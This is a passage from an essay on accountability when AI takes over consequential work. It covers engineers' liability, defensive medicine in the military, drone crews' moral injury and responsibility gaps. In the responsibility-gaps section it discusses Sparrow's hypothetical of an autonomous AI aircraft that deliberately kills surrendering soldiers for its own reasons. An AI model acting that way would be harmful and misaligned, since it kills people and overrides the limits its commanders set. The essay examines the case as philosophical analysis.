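which means that she must bear more than 12.5% of the loss. Her decision then depends on how the law, her insurance and her clients treat her after a failure.

| Arrangement | Her own loss if the design fails | Average saving to her from the check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays for everything | $1,000,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| She owes everything but owns only $100,000 | $100,000 | $800 | No |
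| Her insurer pays all but the first $50,000 | $50,000 | $400 | No |
| Her insurer or employer pays everything | $0 | $0 | No |
| Her insurer pays, but she loses $200,000 of future work | $200,000 | $1,600 | Yes |

Making an engineer liable for the whole loss is not enough to make her careful if she cannot pay it. This is perhaps why Hammurabi's code punished a builder with death, rather than a fine, if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. But a fully insured engineer may still be careful if a failure would lose her clients.

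Insurance does not have to make her careless either. Once the insurer bears the loss, it gains $8,000 from each check, so it could take $3,000 off the premium of any engineer who documents one. A fully insured engineer would then commission the check, because doing so would leave her $2,000 better off. This works only if the insurer can tell whether a check was really done or the engineer just signed for it.

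AI could make the size of the engineer's stake matter less in two ways. If an AI could do an equally good check for $10, she would need to bear only 0.125% of the loss to find it worthwhile. And if an AI produced designs that failed only 0.05% of the time, the $1,000 check could save at most $500 on average, so even an engineer who bore the whole loss would have no financial reason to pay for it.

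Taleb and Sandis add that exposure removes bad risk-takers as well as deterring them. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering people. Removal works poorly when failures are rare. If an engineer never checks and each design has a 1% chance of failing, the engineer has a 60% chance of seeing no failure in a career of 50 designs (0.99 to the power of 50). One who always checks still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure. A profession that expelled people after a single collapse would keep most of its careless members and lose some of its careful ones. Removal also doesn't depend on having something to lose, since a hospital can withdraw an AI tool after bad results.

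### Doctors whose patients could not sue

The engineer in the example paid for her own checks. If a client were paying, she would welcome a further check that cost $5,000 and prevented only $1,000 of expected loss, because a person who bears some of the loss from failure and none of the cost of prevention will want too much prevention. Doctors have the same incentive, since they seldom pay for the tests they order. They use the term "defensive medicine" for tests and treatments that protect the doctor from a lawsuit more than they help the patient.

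The effect of the risk of being sued is hard to measure, because almost every patient can sue. The American military is an exception. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023) reports that many lower courts have applied the ruling to medical malpractice. Spouses, children and retirees can sue, as can active-duty patients whom the military sends to a civilian hospital.

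Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used records from 2003 to 2013 to see what difference this made. They compared the treatment of active-duty inpatients on base, who could not sue, with the treatment of those off base, who could. Since military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, they made the same comparison for patients who could sue in both places and subtracted one difference from the other. They also used the closures of military hospitals, of which they list 15 during the period. After a closure, people who had lived within 40 miles of a military hospital became 23% less likely to receive inpatient care at one, and the active-duty patients who went to civilian hospitals instead gained the right to sue.

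Where patients could not sue, doctors provided about 5% less inpatient care. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, reports that diagnostic testing was 22% lower. Frakes and Gruber found no measurably worse outcomes among patients who could not sue, on measures including deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents.

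They call their evidence suggestive, and there are reasons for caution. Military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from extra tests. Active-duty patients are healthier than most. In the whole sample of nearly 2.5 million, fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, so a small harm could have gone unnoticed.

These doctors risked their professional records but not their own money. Under the US Code's *Defense of certain suits arising out of medical malpractice* (2021), a claim against the government replaces any suit against the military doctor, so a doctor who harmed a soldier's wife through negligence paid no damages either. *Understanding Medical Liability In Military Medicine* (Stankus, 2009) describes how a central committee reviews each clinician after a payout. If it finds negligence, the clinician's name goes into the National Practitioner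 Data Bank, which may make it harder to get a civilian job years later. Because Frakes and Gruber subtract the general difference between military and civilian hospitals, their estimate should mostly reflect the effect of allowing claims that the government pays, compared with allowing no claims. On that reading, a threat to their records was enough to make doctors order many more tests.

Civilian evidence is consistent with this but weaker. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* reports that American emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. This is a correlation across states and years, so something other than fear of lawsuits may explain it. More intensive care is also not always wasted. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*,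 compared births on and off military bases and found that care off base used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. They compared public with private care as a whole, so these differences may have had nothing to do with lawsuits.

The study partly supports the incentive argument. Doctors do respond to what they stand to lose, but in this case they did so by protecting themselves, and their patients did not measurably benefit. Doctors who could not be sued did not become noticeably careless. They still had colleagues, superiors and consciences, so the study cannot show how doctors with nothing at all to lose would behave. But it is evidence against the idea that doctors need the threat of a lawsuit to take proper care.

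### Mutual risk and the licence to kill

Unlike doctors and engineers, soldiers may kill people deliberately. Outside war, a person may normally kill only someone who poses a grave and immediate threat. But the laws of war permit soldiers to kill an enemy conscript asleep in his barracks, even though he poses no such threat and may have had no say in whether his country went to war.

One traditional explanation of why soldiers on both sides may kill is that each side puts the other at risk. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argues that attacks made without danger to the attacker, which United States forces could increasingly carry out, strain this justification. Without mutual risk, he concludes, war has to become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions. A police officer may not shoot someone merely for belonging to an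 enemy organisation and needs a reason that applies to that person in particular.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Moral Predators* (2010). He holds that a commander who orders someone to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to unnecessary lethal risk. If a drone can do the job as well and as justly as a pilot in a cockpit, the commander has a duty to use the drone. Likewise, an army with a bomb-disposal robot would need a good reason to send a person instead. Strawser also denies that drones are new in principle and, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), sees them as the latest step in a long history of moving warriors away from their enemies for their own protection. Anyone who objects to drones because of the distance involved therefore has to explain why artillery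 was acceptable.

Strawser's duty to keep soldiers out of danger depends on the goal being good. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that this duty is less compelling if the soldiers' orders are unjust, and that one-sided killing is less disturbing if the targets were about to commit ethnic cleansing or a serious terrorist attack. So neither the presence nor the absence of risk seems to justify a killing by itself. Kahn could reply that soldiers rarely know whether their war is just, and that mutual risk was supposed to mean they didn't have to decide. But individuals in a war have never shared the risk equally. A general in a bunker may be in less danger than a cook near the front, and no one thinks the cook has a better right to give the order to fire.

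The concern about who bears the risk is stronger. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some of them could. A pilot who flies higher to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and can no longer distinguish a bus from a troop carrier, shifts risk from himself to civilians. But a drone that lets its crew watch a building for two days before deciding whether to strike may make civilians safer as well as the crew. Strawser's principle permits using the drone and does not excuse careless bombing by the pilot.

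It matters for the stake condition that Kahn's argument is about whether an officer may kill a certain person, not whether the officer must answer for it. If Kahn is right, an officer in no danger has more to answer for than one in a trench, because membership of the enemy's army is no longer enough to justify killing someone. The argument also does not apply to the other professions. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient has agreed to it, and putting her own health at risk would give her no further right to do so. Whether officers who kill in safety feel the seriousness of killing is a separate question, and the evidence on drone crews suggests that many do.

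### Being open to blame

The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant care about what professionals can lose for a different reason. They hold that blame accomplishes something only if it can affect the person who receives it.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, first argue that a lack of knowledge and control is not unique to AI. Psychologists have found that hunger, fatigue and unnoticed biases influence people's choices, and that people often invent reasons when asked why they acted. Researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. But if even some are sound, people regularly act without full knowledge and control, and we still hold them responsible.

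To explain how that can be justified, Vallor and Vierkant draw on P. F. Strawson (not the Strawser of the drone debate). Strawson thought philosophers should start from the way people actually hold each other responsible, through feelings such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. Later philosophers, including Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, added that the practice has a purpose. In their view, being a responsible person is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and people maintain it by learning how others react to what they do. Blame responds to a past harm, but its purpose is to make the person who caused it more responsive to moral reasons next time.

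That can work only if the person is vulnerable, in the sense that shame, guilt and the loss of other people's trust matter to her. Software has no such vulnerability, and the people behind it may be out of reach. Vallor and Vierkant compare two patients, each left permanently disabled by a wrong diagnosis. One was diagnosed by a clinician whose reputation, confidence, finances and professional standing are at stake. The clinician may not know why she made the mistake, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it, and the patient's distress may lead the clinician to consult a colleague more often. The other patient uploaded test results to an automated system. A medical evaluator, working in a team with engineers and data scientists, samples the system's output from time to time and has never met her. Neither the patient nor anyone on the team is clear about who should answer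 to her.

Vallor and Vierkant then suppose instead that the evaluator had also invented and built the system and was its only user. He might understand the error no better than the team did, but he would obviously be the person to face the patient. They conclude that the team's case lacked a person in the right relation to the patient, someone she had trusted and who was open to her response.

This openness is not enough for accountability. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline agent facing a stranded passenger. Automated systems have rebooked him and lost his bags, and the agent can do little except read him what is on the screen. She is vulnerable to his anger, but both know it would be unfair to direct it at her. A doctor who had to sign an AI's recommendations without time to examine them would be in much the same position, except that she could also lose her licence.

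One objection to this approach is that it focuses on feelings when it should focus on conduct. Dane Leigh Gogoshin has argued that a machine which reliably follows moral norms can count as responsible, since engineers can correct its behaviour without making it ashamed. If blame serves only to improve behaviour, retraining would seem to do as well. Vallor and Vierkant answer that blame is supposed to develop a person's own grasp of moral reasons, which retraining a machine does not do. They also maintain that honest talk about a harm between people who can hurt each other builds trust and solidarity, and that this would be valuable even if something else could regulate behaviour. The second answer seems better, since an injured patient may want an apology from someone who understands what she has lost, and an updated model does not replace that. But many patients would give up the apology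 for a lower chance of injury, and Vallor and Vierkant do not establish how much safety it is worth.

### Taking the stakes away one at a time

A surgeon who removes half a patient's thyroid puts her own body at no risk. If she damages a nerve, the patient will be hoarse. Most people would say that she owes him more care because he bears all the danger, and nobody infers that she has less to answer for because she bears none.

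American judges have no financial stake in their decisions either, because litigants cannot sue them for damages over judicial acts. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl believed she was having her appendix out. When she later learned the truth and sued, the Supreme Court ruled that he was immune. The usual defence of immunity is that judges who feared a lawsuit from every loser would decide cases partly to protect themselves, much as doctors order tests for fear of being sued. Judges normally remain accountable in other ways. They give reasons in public, higher courts can overturn their decisions, and they can be removed for serious misconduct. These protections failed the girl because she did not know there was a decision to appeal. Damages might have compensated her, but a hearing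 with somebody to speak for her could have prevented the sterilisation.

Judges also show that "a stake in the outcome" is ambiguous. A judge who owns shares in one of the companies before her has such a stake, so she must not hear the case. A surgeon who will earn a fee only if the patient agrees to an operation has one too, and it makes her advice less trustworthy. Parsons and Rodman need professionals to have a stake in having judged well. A good decision can turn out badly, and patients sue over bad results, so malpractice law is a clumsy way of giving doctors that stake.

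An insured engineer can have even less at stake and still be accountable. If a bridge she designed collapses after she has retired, and her insurer pays for it, she has no licence or clients to lose. An inquiry can still ask her why she chose that design, and she can explain it, admit that she was wrong, and find it hard to face the victims' families. If she were so indifferent that neither evidence nor reproach affected what she thought or did, investigators could still learn from her how the bridge fell, but they would be using her as a source of evidence, as they might use the design software's logs.

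Accountability itself, then, requires only a small stake. Other people must be able to ask the professional for her reasons, and both their request and their judgement of her answer must be able to matter to her. In this weak sense the stake condition is true. Bodily danger and personal liability for damages are incentives rather than part of the condition, and an institution should judge them by whether they improve decisions. Licences, disciplinary records and careers fall in between. A retired engineer can be accountable without them, but a profession cannot inspect its members' consciences, so it needs some way to make indifferent members listen.

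When an AI does the consequential work, some people still have something to lose. The endocrinologist who approves the AI's recommendation can lose her licence, her reputation and sleep over it, whether or not she studied the scans. The people who chose the tool, set its thresholds and decided how many cases she must approve in an hour may never hear the patient's name. If the hospital gives her no time to judge the cases, it leaves her bearing the risk for decisions she could not properly assess.

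## Remote operators: responsibility without bodily danger

Drone crews are the best available test of whether people still feel responsible for killing when it puts them in no danger. A fighter in Syria cannot shoot back at a pilot in Nevada, so the pilot risks mostly peace of mind. If safety made crews indifferent to the people they kill, few of them would meet even the weak stake condition, which requires only that other people's reproach can matter to them.

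### What the crews do

Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes how the Royal Air Force (RAF) uses the Reaper, a large armed drone. Lee, who works on politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, studied the RAF's two Reaper squadrons between 2016 and 2018, interviewing 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones and 24 spouses or partners. The crews work in Nevada or Lincolnshire. A pilot flies the aircraft, a sensor operator controls the camera and guides the missiles, and a mission intelligence coordinator relays information between the crew and analysts elsewhere.

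A crew may watch one man for weeks before a strike, learning when he eats, when he drives to the mosque and how he plays with his children. The pilot needs a series of authorisations to fire, and may start that process five or six times for every shot. The missile can then take half a minute to arrive. Lee sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath throughout while guiding a missile onto an Islamic State fighter on a motorbike, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest. Afterwards the crew keeps the aircraft overhead. One pilot described seeing a wife and children receive a body, and someone sobbing so hard that they convulsed.

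Remote crews go home when their shift ends. One sensor operator, a governor of his local school, spent three days canoeing and abseiling with its pupils. Eighteen hours after he got back, he was at work, where he watched someone behead a prisoner and could not stop it.

Lee's paradox is that Reaper crews are farther from the people they kill than aircrew have ever been, yet see them more closely than aircrew had for decades. In 1918 the fighter pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards. Bomber crews in the Second World War flew as high as 25,000 feet and could not make out individuals, and by 2003 the RAF had a missile it could launch from more than 500 kilometres away. Reaper crews may be thousands of kilometres away, but at full magnification they see their targets about as closely as McCudden did. Bradley Strawser describes drones as one more step away from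 the enemy, but that is true only of the crews' physical distance.

### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress disorder

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, failed to prevent or witnessed what one believes is deeply wrong. Researchers have not agreed on a more precise definition, and it is not a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). PTSD can follow exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. Exposure through a screen counts only if it is part of a person's work, as it is for drone crews. PTSD symptoms last more than a month and include unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders of the event, negative moods and being constantly on edge.

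*Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury* (Woolley, 2025) treats PTSD as a response to fear, and moral injury as a matter of guilt, shame or betrayal. Woolley is an RAF wing commander who reviewed the research for a master's thesis. A soldier who survives a roadside bomb may have nightmares about it without thinking that he did anything wrong, while a drone operator may be ashamed of a strike even though she was never afraid during it.

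One event can cause both symptoms of PTSD and self-blame. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes "Tom", an American sensor operator who watched a man for several weeks and then guided a missile to his house. A wounded man came out of the ruins carrying a toddler who was not moving. Tom had nightmares and intrusive memories of the child's body, which are typical of PTSD. He also blamed himself and avoided birthday parties and cookouts.

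Neither condition measures felt responsibility. The operator who watched the beheading may have been deeply distressed, but he did not cause it and could not have prevented it. Moral injury can also be a response to what other people did. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who studied veterans of the Vietnam War, defined it as a betrayal of what is right by someone in authority. An operator who believes that a strike was justified may take full responsibility for it and have no symptoms. A survey of symptoms will therefore include some people who were not responsible for what distressed them and miss some who know they are responsible for a great deal.

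### What the surveys measured

Published rates of distress and PTSD among American drone crews range from under 2% to over 10%, largely because researchers counted different things. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues gave questionnaires to Air Force crews. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) relied mainly on medical and personnel records.

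| Sample | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,094 Air Force drone crew (published 2014) | High emotional distress | 10.72% |
| The same 1,094 crew | High levels of PTSD symptoms | 1.57% |
| Air Force drone crew (published 2019) | Symptoms that meet the criteria for PTSD | 6.2% |
| 2,856 enlisted Army drone operators, 2012–2014 | A PTSD diagnosis in their records | 3.26% |
| 675,692 other enlisted soldiers, 2012–2014 | A PTSD diagnosis in their records | 6.87% |

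The rates of 10.72% and 1.57% come from the same people, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap. According to Woolley, the distressed crew members reported anger, anxiety, poor concentration, trouble sleeping, friction with colleagues and heavier drinking. Overwork can cause all of these. The researchers did not ask about guilt or shame.

The difference between the two Air Force rates for PTSD is harder to explain. Norrholm and colleagues put recent estimates at about 4% to 6% and earlier ones at around 1% or below. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that crews are getting worse, because rates also depend on how researchers count cases. Counting only people with a high overall level of symptoms leaves out someone with moderate symptoms of every kind, who may still meet the criteria for PTSD. Neither counting by overall level nor counting by the criteria is equivalent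 to a clinician's diagnosis. Estimates for troops returning from Iraq and Afghanistan run from 4% to 18%.

In the Army records, drone operators had a 34% lower chance than other soldiers of receiving a PTSD diagnosis at any given time, after adjustment for age, combat deployment and other differences (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%). Nelson and colleagues find this reassuring but offer several possible explanations for the difference. Repeated exposure may dull operators' emotions, as critics who compare the work to a video game suppose. The Army may pick resilient people for the job, or such people may choose it. Operators may also play down their symptoms to keep working. They were 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD, although those who were screened scored about the same as other soldiers.

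However, the Army study is a poor test of how killing from a safe distance affects operators. Army drones mostly fly lower and over shorter distances than the Air Force's, often in direct support of troops, and 58% of the operators had been on a combat deployment. Nelson and colleagues also could not distinguish operators who had taken part in a strike from those who had only done reconnaissance.

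The most direct evidence on responsibility comes from *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), in which Air Force medical researchers surveyed about 370 people who work with remotely piloted aircraft (RPA). The survey covered 16 types of "vicarious combat exposure", or combat experienced through a screen, and three forms of moral injury, which concern what people witnessed, what they did themselves and how others betrayed them. Events that involved noncombatants or gave people a sense of responsibility had the strongest links to moral injury. Combat exposure was linked to moral injury about twice as strongly as support from colleagues and leaders was.

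This suggests that crews respond to who gets hurt and to their own part in it, not just to the sight of violence. But the links were strongest with moral injury from what people witnessed, rather than from what they did. Feeling responsible is also close to feeling guilty, so some overlap with moral injury is unsurprising. Colon Rivera and colleagues add that the people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave, and a survey of serving personnel would then miss them.

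### The "PlayStation mentality"

Critics of drones feared that crews would feel too little. In 2010 Chris Cole, Mary Dobbing and Amy Hailwood argued that operators see "mere blips on a screen" rather than human beings, and that distance makes them more willing to attack. Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, compared the work to a computer game.

Lee's interviews contradict the claim about what crews perceive. Almost all the crew members described a racing heart and a surge of adrenaline before a strike, though for some this lessened over time. Jamie, an intelligence coordinator, had served on the ground in Afghanistan and joined the Reaper force to protect soldiers there. His first strike destroyed a Taliban vehicle full of explosives and also killed several civilians. His crew, who had acted on the best available intelligence, kept watching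 for hours and saw people remove the bodies. "You never want to forget," he told Lee. Jamie had broken no rule, but he seems to have felt the same agent-regret as Bernard Williams's lorry driver.

Jake, a sensor operator, once had to choose which of two men to kill because a single missile could not hit both. He could lawfully kill either, but he asked himself what right he had to decide which man would live another sixty years and have grandchildren. Other crew members felt responsible when they did not attack. Ross said the hard times were when he had to hold fire, perhaps because civilians were nearby, and leave someone free to kill others.

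The claim that distance makes killing easier is harder to dismiss. One very experienced crew member told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely changed. Ken, who had left the Reaper force, missed the thrill of planning attacks, which he said he had enjoyed. Jake hated having killed people, but he also hated that "I seem to be able to live with it now". Lee thinks that people at either extreme are rare and that most crew members fall somewhere in between.

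Danger does not prevent detachment, though. McCudden risked his life on every flight, and in 1918 he wrote that he had no feeling for a German gunner he saw fall from an aircraft. Detachment does not always make people reckless, either. The crew member who felt cold also said that he followed the rules of engagement. Lee did not interview infantry or fighter pilots for comparison, so he cannot show that drone crews feel more or less than they do. Crews who know that the public compares them to gamers also have a reason to stress how seriously they take the work. The interviews still refute the general claim that people who kill from safety do not see their targets as human.

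### Tiredness, secrecy and selection

Some of the distress may have little to do with killing. RAF crews were meant to work for six days and then have three off, but the schedule was rarely that generous. "He's tired all the time," one partner told Lee, and many others said much the same. One man's wife came home after an intense period and almost collapsed in tears, which he blamed on exhaustion as well as that day's operation. Norrholm and colleagues cite a study of Air Force records from 2003 to 2019 in which pilots of both drones and crewed aircraft had more trouble sleeping than most other personnel. Both groups had fewer mental health problems than others in the Air Force.

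Tiredness alone cannot easily explain why events involving noncombatants were so strongly linked to moral injury, since a bad shift pattern should affect people whatever they see. But Colon Rivera and colleagues did not include shift patterns in their analysis, and crews who work the longest hours may also see the most civilian deaths.

Secrecy adds to the strain because crew members cannot tell their families what happened at work. The strain is also harder to study because of this secrecy and because aircrew avoid doctors who might ground them. Woolley reports that senior RAF medical officers reviewed health records in 2017 and found no more mental illness among drone crews than in the rest of the armed forces. But crews and their families described more drinking, tiredness and unstable moods around the time of a strike.

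Woolley has good reason to think that diagnoses understate the problem, but her estimate is too speculative. She suggests that moral injury could account for the 10% of American crew with high distress, because a study of 90 US Marines implied that it might be five times as common as PTSD. Five times the crews' PTSD rate of 1.57% is less than 8%, and nobody had asked the drone crews about guilt.

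She also argues that if nobody in the RAF suffered moral injury, that might be a sign of something seriously wrong with its culture. If crews could kill civilians by mistake and feel nothing, reproach would have little effect on them. But a person can recover and still be responsible. Jamie can remember the people who died and explain what his crew did without being disabled by guilt, and treating his distress would not excuse the strike.

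### Medals and an official study

In 2013 the Pentagon introduced the Distinguished Warfare Medal to honour drone operators. Troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), and the Pentagon soon cancelled it. In 2016 it introduced an "R" device instead, a small letter for "remote" that attaches to other medals.

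Part of the objection was that the medal would have ranked above the Bronze Star, which soldiers can earn for bravery under fire. One can believe that courage in the face of death deserves the higher honour and still hold drone crews no less accountable, because accountability concerns the reasons for a decision rather than the danger faced by the person making it.

British crews had similar grievances. Woolley reports that for a long time they could not earn operational medals because they did not deploy, and that their flying badges were a different colour from other aircrew's. Lawrence Wilkerson, a retired US Army colonel, called a warrior who goes on killing with complete immunity "a murderer", which is an extreme form of the fairness argument about riskless war. Woolley thinks such attitudes add to crews' shame. If she is right, crews are open to blame in the way the weak stake condition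 requires, though much of this blame is undeserved.

Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone crews, including moral injury. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the study must cover people who analyse images or assess targets as well as those who fly the drones, and must compare them with crews of conventional combat aircraft and personnel in non-flying combat roles. It must also examine shift work and lost sleep, so it could help to separate their effects from those of killing. The order is part of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Pentagon therefore has until 18 December 2026 to report, and no report appeared to have been published by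 5 December.

### From choosing a target to approving one

The crews in these studies did much of the consequential work themselves. They watched a man, helped to establish who he was, decided when to fire within the limits of their authorisation, and saw the result. An officer who approves targets that an AI has selected might do none of this. The surveys and interviews were not designed to study such officers, so we can use them to understand that role only if we can tell which part of the work makes people feel responsible.

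Seeing the harm seems to affect people a great deal, even when they made none of the decisions that led to it. Norrholm and colleagues describe "Jane", who investigated drone accidents for the US Air Force and repeatedly watched footage of collisions and unintended deaths. She developed PTSD and strong guilt, but at first she told her therapist that she couldn't have PTSD because "I just watched videos". They also cite a study that sorted drone crew members into distressed and healthy groups. The distressed group contained more imagery analysts, who study the images but do not fire, and more pilots who had carried out strikes.

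The evidence here about people who act without seeing the people they harm is only anecdotal. Lee quotes Leonard Cheshire, an RAF bomber pilot who wrote of a Second World War raid on Cologne in which he took part. Cheshire wrote that the morale of the German citizen was burning along with the city, and did not mention that citizens were burning too. His wording followed the official language of the time, so it may not reveal what he felt. But it fits the worry that an officer who sees a list of coordinates will feel less than a crew who have watched a man play with his children.

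The opposite worry is that AI will leave people feeling responsible for deaths over which they had no real control. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, reports on a training conference for US Army chaplains in Europe. One of its concerns was that automation may speed up decisions so much that soldiers have little chance to think about whether what they are doing is right. Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, told Campbell that moral injury could arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". He cautioned that it is not yet known whether AI increases moral injury, and called for more research on the people who operate different systems. Laboratory studies of people's sense of agency are also relevant, though they don't involve real deaths.

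Strong feelings of responsibility would not show that an approver was accountable in the sense that matters. Jane felt guilty about deaths she had not caused. An officer with a few seconds for each target might feel responsible for every death and still be unable to tell an inquiry why a particular man was on the list. Making officers watch footage of each strike they approved would probably make them feel more responsible, but they would have better reasons for their approvals only if the army showed them the evidence before the strike and gave them enough time to reject the target.

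## Responsibility gaps: whether some harms are nobody's fault

An officer who cannot explain why an AI system put a man on a target list may deserve little blame for the man's death. Perhaps the people who built the system or the general who ordered its use deserve the blame instead. But some philosophers think AI can cause harms for which blame seems appropriate even though nobody meets the conditions for it. They call this a responsibility gap.

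Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys the debate and defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people firmly believe someone should bear and how much can be assigned to anyone under the leading theories. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because on reflection nobody thinks anyone is to blame. A gap can also be partial, as when several people deserve some blame for a disaster, but less in total than it seems to call for.

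### The argument for a gap

The argument has two classic sources, one about learning machines in general and one about weapons. Combined, they run as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it will do.
2. The makers of a learning machine lack that control.
3. The people who use it lack that control too.
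4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine.
5. Yet someone ought to be to blame for some of the harms it causes.

If all five are true, those harms leave a gap.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for the first three. He explains that the operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

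Learning machines disrupt this arrangement. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it by looking at its outputs. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error while people use them, so earlier tests go out of date and mistakes are part of how the systems improve.

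One of Matthias's examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely. When it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer, Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmers, because they did the best they could. A senior pathologist could not have checked the diagnosis either, because the system is meant for places that don't have one.

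The example is weaker than it looks. The designers knew there would be false alarms and chose to accept them, so they could foresee the kind of error, though not which patients would suffer it. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it cannot rule out mistakes, but a surgeon cannot rule them out either, and we still expect her to know her complication rate. Someone also decided to send the system to a clinic that had no means of confirming a diagnosis. The point about continued learning applies only to systems that change in use. A model with fixed weights can still surprise its makers, but a hospital can measure how often it is wrong.

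Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, supplies the last two premises. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

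The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous the system is, the less its programmers determine what it chooses, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have grown up and left home. Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery, because whoever gives the order to fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Sparrow allows this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but if the machine chooses its own targets, he thinks it unfair to punish an officer for choices that the officer did not control. Blaming the machine itself would imply that it is appropriate to punish it, but punishment has to make the offender suffer, and no existing weapon can suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

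Sparrow defends the fifth premise on moral grounds. He holds that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone can be held responsible for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made that decision and why. An army that cannot meet this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. An army that uses such weapons must therefore either wrong the people they kill or risk punishing an officer unfairly, so Sparrow concludes that using them is unethical.

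He adds that human approval does not entirely remove the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on an AI that interprets radar data and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the AI is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame for shooting down a friendly aircraft. An officer who approves a list of targets is in a similar position.

### Several things can be missing

Blame is only one thing people want after a harm. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and John Danaher has described a fifth, the retribution gap. The examples below apply these distinctions to the professions.

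| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A weapon hits an ambulance because of a fault that no careful tester could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own conduct | A doctor can tell her patient only that the AI recommended surgery |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain | A city cannot learn why software chose a bridge's design, because the vendor keeps its method secret |
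| Active responsibility | People's grasp of how their own work relates to what the technology does | An engineer tunes one component without realising that her change affects the whole system |
| Retribution | A fitting target for the punishment that the public wants | An autonomous drone kills a family, and no officer has committed a crime |

These gaps need different remedies. If the city makes the vendor disclose its method, residents get their reasons, but as Da Silva notes, an explanation does not give them anyone to blame. He would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch he defines, since solving one of the other problems could leave that mismatch unresolved.

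Daniel Tigard uses the different senses of "responsibility" to argue that many supposed gaps are not gaps. If the word covers giving reasons as well as taking blame, someone can often answer for a harm even when nobody is culpable. This is convincing for a patient who mainly wants to know what happened to her and whether it will happen to others, but it will not satisfy one who believes that somebody wronged her.

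Danaher worries that people, who expect the law to deal with their desire to see wrongdoers punished, may lose faith in it if it repeatedly finds nobody to punish. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports two replies. Steven Kraaijeveld questions the retributive intuitions behind this worry, and Peter Königs argues that sanctions designed to prevent future harm can also satisfy the public's desire for justice. If an army grounds a type of drone and fines its manufacturer, the bereaved family may feel that the law took their loss seriously, but they may also feel that a fine is a poor substitute for a trial. Convicting an innocent officer to please them would still be worse.

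### What the critics deny

Königs argues that developers and users do have the control needed for responsibility. According to Da Silva, he calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because existing AI does not cause harm independently of what developers and users do, and they are to blame when they were reckless or malicious. Schulzke makes a related argument about armies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He would hold developers responsible to the extent that a weapon's design explains what it did, and officers and officials to the extent that they enabled or failed to constrain it.

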